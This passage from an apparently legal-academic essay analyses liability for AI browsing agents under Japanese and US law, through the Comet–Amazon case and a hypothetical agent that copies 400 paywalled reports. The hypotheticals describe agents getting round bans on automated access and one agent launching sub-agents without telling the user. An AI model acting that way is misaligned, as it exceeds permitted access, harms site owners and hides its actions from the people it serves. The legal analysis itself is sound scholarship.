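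The profit factor depends on facts the Ninth Circuit did not need. If customers subscribe so that the Assistant will shop for them, at least part of the fee pays for its visits to shops. If the Assistant is free, a court could still count the customers it attracts to Perplexity's other products as a source of profit.

A court could reach this result in two ways, following 宮脇's distinction between an operator's own act and a customer's act that the law treats as the operator's. It could hold that sending the instructions is itself part of visiting Amazon. That is the more natural reading of *Rokuraku II*, but the Ninth Circuit was persuaded by the objection that giving instructions is not entering. Or the court could accept that the customer visits Amazon but treat the visit as Perplexity's, as the Supreme Court treated customers' singing as the operator's in *Club Cat's Eye*. This avoids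 the objection but requires more legal construction.

The type of law involved also helps explain the difference between the countries. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a mainly criminal law, so it resolved doubts in Perplexity's favour, while the Japanese courts were interpreting copyright law in civil cases. A Japanese judge might be much less willing to treat one person's act as another's if the result could be a criminal conviction.

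### The best argument for the user

Perplexity's best reply in Japan would come from *Music School*, in which the Supreme Court of Japan held that music schools were not the performers when their students played. Most of the court's reasons fit Comet well. A customer visits Amazon to buy something, and the Assistant helps with that. The customer chooses whether to switch the Assistant on and can stop it at any time. Any fee is for help with browsing, not for admission to Amazon.

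The Supreme Court's choice of factors in *Music School* also helps Perplexity. The High Court had listed the object and method of the performance, citing *Rokuraku II*, but the Supreme Court listed its purpose and form instead. In slides for a December 2022 symposium, Keio University law professor Koji Okumura says it is natural to conclude that the Supreme Court thought the High Court's factors unsuitable. If purpose matters for agents as well, there is a strong argument that the actor is the person whose errand the agent is running.

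The argument has one serious weakness, which is that the Court also relied on a student's playing being complete without any act by the teacher. The student's own fingers produce the music, but Comet's customer may not click on anything after the first instruction. The comparison is good when the customer watches the screen and approves the purchase, but poor when the customer asks for paper towels and goes out for the afternoon, because the Assistant is then doing the shopping itself rather than helping the customer do it. Under the Japanese factors, the customer is probably the actor in the attended visit, and Perplexity could well be the actor in the unattended one.

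Neither *Rokuraku II* nor *Music School* would bind a lower court to a particular answer about AI agents. In a case note on *Music School*, Yusuke Kurihara observes that a ruling based on all the circumstances applies to only a limited range of other cases.

### The 400 reports

In the opening example, an agent copies 400 reports from a subscription site that bans automated access and puts them in a shared folder. Suppose the copying infringes copyright and, in version D, the deployer runs the agent on servers it controls. The table gives the most likely answers.

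| Version | Who copies, on the Japanese factors? | Who copies, if volitional conduct decides? | Who enters the site, on the Ninth Circuit's reading? | Who else may be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** The user orders the agent to get round the ban, and the developer runs it | Probably the developer | The user | The user, and perhaps the developer | In Japan, the user, for encouraging the copying. In the United States, the developer, if it induced the copying, or could supervise it and profited directly |
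| **B.** The user states only the aim, and the developer runs the agent | The developer | Probably the user | Perhaps the developer | The developer, if it carelessly let the agent get round bans. The user, if they ignored a warning |
| **C.** The user states only the aim, and everything runs on the user's machine | The user | Probably the user | The user | The developer, if it promoted infringement or released the software without reasonable precautions |
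| **D.** The user states only the aim, and a deployer offers the agent under its own name | The deployer | Probably the user | Perhaps the deployer | The developer, for a careless design. The deployer, for the access and permissions it gave the agent |

**Copying in version A.** The user chose the site, the reports and the method, so the developer would argue that the agent acted as the user's hands and feet. The book-scanning company made the same argument and lost, and the court's reasons also apply to a developer whose servers download the reports. However, the scanning company could easily tell from the title and author whether a job would infringe. A developer with no practical way to see what the user had ordered would have a stronger case, but would probably still lose. The user could also owe damages for encouraging the infringement.

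**Volitional conduct in versions B, C and D.** The user did not choose how the agent would get in, but did choose which reports to copy. That choice is close to the customer's choice of a programme in *Cablevision*, and does not depend on who owns the servers. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the volitional conduct requirement breaks down for agents because a court looking for a human choice finds only software. In the paper's example, however, the user asks for a report on market trends and the agent picks the sources. If the user in version B had made a similar request, perhaps nobody would have made the choice that American law requires.

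**Entry in versions A and B.** Comet's requests came from the user's computer, but here they come from the developer's servers, so the main reason Perplexity succeeded does not apply. Contact from the developer's servers may still not be enough for liability, because the anti-hacking law requires intentional access. In version A, the user clearly intended the agent to get past the ban and used it as a tool for that purpose. In version B, the user intended a visit to the site, and perhaps nobody intended to get around the ban. The Ninth Circuit left open whether ignoring such a ban makes the access unauthorized.

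In version C, the developer's position in Japan would resemble that of the maker of Winny, although a claim for damages would not require proof of intent. Storia Law, a Japanese law firm, cites a 2012 paper on indirect infringement, written by a working team of the Council for Cultural Affairs. The paper describes suppliers of goods that carry a substantial risk of infringement, who know or should know that infringement is occurring but take no reasonable measures to prevent it. A general agent with many lawful uses might not carry such a risk, but an add-on for getting past paywalls probably would.

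In version D, a deployer that runs the agent, sets its permissions and charges for it looks like the operator in *Rokuraku II*. If the deployer only puts its name on a service that runs entirely in the developer's data centre, a Japanese court might treat the developer, or both companies, as the copier. The deployer's brand would matter more under the revised EU Product Liability Directive.

Putting the reports in the shared folder is a separate act, and the user played a larger part in it because the user told the agent to do it. The user could therefore be liable for sharing the reports even if the developer is liable for copying them.

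### Using the system's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang do not use control to choose an actor. They treat the properties of the AI system as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and took care to prevent:

- The goals built into the system are evidence of intent.
- Its ability to predict outcomes, including any warnings it records, is evidence of what its developer could have foreseen.
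- Its safeguards are evidence of how careful the developer was.

To divide responsibility, a court would draw a graph in which each person, company and AI agent is a point. An arrow between two points stands for something one did to the other, such as designing an agent or giving it a prompt. The court would use the three kinds of evidence to rate each arrow as heavy, moderate or light. Since an AI agent can't be liable, the court would use the graph to trace its conduct back to people and companies.

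Their main example is very similar to the 400 reports. An agent called CreatorBot launches several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Suppose the developer's documents show that it rewarded CreatorBot mainly for speed and the amount of data it collected. If the system also logged warnings of probable infringement before it carried on, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, the developer's arrow would be heavy.

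The user's share of responsibility depends on the prompt. A user who innocently asks for a report on renewable energy bears a small share, especially if CreatorBot does not disclose that it has launched other agents. A user who knows about the weak safeguards and orders CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions bears a large one. In that case, Mukherjee and Chang would consider both the user and the developer responsible, though the user's order might sometimes relieve the developer of responsibility.

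This approach separates versions A and B of the 400 reports more clearly than the Japanese factors do. Under the Japanese factors, the developer is probably the copier in both versions, because it runs the agent each time. On the graph, the user's share would be much larger in version A. The developer's share would also depend on its safeguards, which are not part of a pure control test. Yao's *Acting with AI* likewise examines who planned the harmful step, but Mukherjee and Chang pay more attention to what the developer did before the user arrived.

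However, a court could use control to decide who copied the reports and the graph to decide whether anyone else was careless. A copyright owner who shows that the developer made the copies does not have to prove fault, so even excellent safeguards would not defeat the claim. Evidence about design matters when a claim depends on intent or care.

A model's training data is weak evidence that its developer should have foreseen a risk. Under one proposal, developers who train a model on documents about a risk should not be able to claim ignorance of it. But a model trained on much of the internet has processed documents about almost every known risk, so nearly everything would become foreseeable. The proposal leaves courts to work out the limits. A specific warning in a log is much better evidence, provided somebody could have acted on it in time.

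The paper also applies the method to a robotaxi accident in San Francisco in October 2023. After another car knocked a pedestrian into its path, a Cruise vehicle misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The paper notes that Waymo's vehicles brake to a full stop after a collision, which is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. It also uses Cruise's later recall to show that the company should have foreseen the problem, but a recall after an accident mainly shows what the company has learned from it.

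American copyright law has also changed since they wrote. They suggest that a pattern of infringement could help prove the knowledge needed for contributory liability. After *Cox*, knowledge alone is not enough, so collecting data would be useful only if it helped show that the developer had induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

### When nobody can separate the contributions

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) take a more radical view in a companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They describe agents whose behaviour is partly random, changes as the user interacts with them and adapts to new situations. They argue that with such agents it can become impossible to separate the user's contribution from the AI's.

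In their view, the law can usually allocate responsibility if either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee how people will use the system. For example, a person who drafts a contract with a chatbot can check the text, and the maker of a medical diagnostic tool knows what the tool is for. An agent may weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight, because the user does not see each step and the developer does not know what tasks the agent will receive.

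One proposal is to stop tracing each act to its origin and look instead at who had control beforehand, through design and deployment. In areas where AI could do serious harm, developers could be strictly liable, and the organisations that deploy AI would also bear more responsibility. Companies that could prove they had tested and monitored their systems carefully would be less liable. Users would remain responsible for foreseeable misuse. For common but smaller harms, the proposal includes compensation funds like the American scheme for vaccine injuries, so that victims would not have to prove who caused what.

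This test is still about control, but over the system rather than a particular step. Version B would be straightforward because the developer designed the agent and runs it, so the site would not have to prove why the agent got round the ban. Version C would be harder because the developer controlled the design but the user controlled the deployment.

The premise seems too broad for many disputes over agents. The paper argues that logs record what goes into and comes out of a system but not how the system adapted in between. That makes it hard to decide who thought of an idea in a jointly written text. But for the 400 reports, a log of the user's instruction and the agent's requests would show who named the site and when the agent got round the ban. A court can usually divide responsibility for those acts without knowing why the model chose one route over another.

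Reducing liability for careful companies also brings back the problem in Alice's case. If good testing let the developer avoid paying, the hacked cloud provider might again bear the loss. A compensation fund would cover that loss, but someone would have to pay into it.

### Control is a matter of degree

A user may choose the website while the developer chooses the model and the deployer sets a spending limit. Each has some control, but a court must rule that each either is or is not the actor, so small technical differences could decide who bears all the liability.

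The law can reduce this problem by applying the control test to each step separately. The user may control what the agent looks for, while the developer controls whether it can ignore a ban. More than one person can also be responsible for the same step. In tort cases, many American courts already divide damages according to each defendant's share of the fault.

Liability can also vary with authority. Mukherjee and Chang give an example from Roman law, in which an enslaved person could not be sued but could do business for a master. The master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered. If he had only let the enslaved person manage a fund, he was liable for related deals only up to the fund's value. A modern rule could similarly make a user fully liable for steps they ordered, and liable for other steps only up to the budget they gave the agent. That would be fair to someone like Alice, but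 an injured stranger would need another defendant to recover the rest of the loss.

Mukherjee and Chang hope statistical methods could estimate how much of a result came from the user's prompts and how much from the AI. Such estimates might help a court, but a party can contribute a lot to a result without deserving much of the blame. For example, a user's two-word order to ignore a ban may matter more than thousands of routine steps by the software.

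### Would providers supervise less?

If control creates liability, a provider may have a reason to monitor its agents less. The Tokyo High Court treated the ability of File Rogue's operator to recognise infringing files and ban users as a factor against the operator. An agent provider might decide it is safer not to build tools for detecting infringement or banning users.

The provider would gain little by not monitoring its agents. In *Rokuraku II*, control depended on managing the recorders, not on watching what customers recorded. Similarly, a provider that stopped monitoring would still run the servers and could still change the software. Poor supervision would also be evidence of carelessness. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, a developer that lets its agent launch other agents without telling the user takes on more responsibility.

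A provider could lower its risk more effectively by moving the agent to the user's machine. This can transfer real control, because the user can then inspect the agent and stop it, and the developer can no longer correct it remotely. But a provider can also move only the browser and keep making the decisions on its own servers. A court concerned with control should therefore examine who makes the decisions as well as which computer contacts the website.

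Good safeguards could still make a provider look like the actor. Courts can treat safeguards as evidence of care in a negligence claim, but care is no defence to direct copyright infringement. A legislature would have to create such a defence, perhaps based on Mukherjee and Chang's proposal for companies that test and monitor their systems properly.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. A control test still works here because someone always operates the model, even though the developer does not. The operator is either a company that hosts the model for its customers, as in version D, or a user who runs it at home.

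The more serious difficulty is that a home user may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a control test gives the victim little help. A court could still examine whether the developer was careless in releasing the model, and whether somebody later removed its safeguards. That person could be liable for doing so even if they did not give the final instruction. Holding a careful developer liable would need a reason other than control, such as its ability to insure against the harm. That liability would discourage the release of open models, including those that most people use lawfully.

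### Would users escape blame?

Even if the developer is the actor in version A, a user who deliberately ordered the agent to get round the ban could still be responsible, because the user encouraged the copying and may have intended the unlawful entry. Mukherjee and Chang would also hold users responsible if they exploit a known weakness or deliberately avoid learning what the agent is doing.

A vague instruction protects the person who gives it better than an unlawful order does. A business could learn that asking for "everything about our competitors" brings in material it could never openly request. It may have a good excuse the first time, but a much weaker one if it repeats the instruction after seeing restricted documents in the results.

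Experience with self-driving cars suggests that the opposite mistake is also likely. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, since federal investigators found that she had been distracted. But Mukherjee and Chang, borrowing the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", warn that the nearest human can be blamed for what a system does even when they barely control it. A test that considers the developer's control as well as the user's makes this less likely.

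### Chains of agents from several companies

Control is hardest to trace when one company's agent passes work to agents from other companies. Suppose company X's agent receives the order for the reports, then finds company Y's agent to enter the site and company Z's agent to copy the files.

Srinivasan explains why existing rules are hard to apply here. Product liability rules for defective components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, so a court would have to decide whether X assembled a product when its software chose the parts during the task. California's AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies should pay. The site might also be unable to prove what each agent did, because many systems do not record what passes between them.

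She proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, including the agent involved, the instructions it received, its output and the company that built it. Each agent would need an identity that others can verify, since a log entry is of little use if nobody can trace it to a company. Some of the technical standards exist or are in development, but no law requires companies to use them in this way.

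For liability, she suggests three possible rules. Suppose the site loses $100,000, and a court assigns half the responsibility to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, which is bankrupt:

- If each company pays only its own share, the site recovers $80,000.
- If the companies are jointly and severally liable, the site can recover the full $100,000 from X. X can then seek $30,000 from Y, and has to bear Z's unpaid $20,000 unless the court divides it between them.
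- If the law presumes that X is primarily responsible, the site can begin with X without first proving which agent went wrong. X can try to show that the fault lay elsewhere.

The presumption fits a control test well. X designed the software that chose Y's agent and could have limited that choice to companies with reliable records and insurance, even if it did not control what Y's agent did. X is also the company the user dealt with, so the injured party has a better chance of finding it. The presumption would be unfair if X could never rebut it, for example where Y had falsely said its agent could not enter restricted sites.

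Records will help less when the agents form no clear chain. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had about 1.5 million in February 2026, an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others. Perhaps no single developer or user controlled that process. Mukherjee and Chang would then examine the platform's decision to let the agents interact without moderation. This gives the victim a possible defendant, but they would still have to show that reasonable moderation would have prevented the harm.
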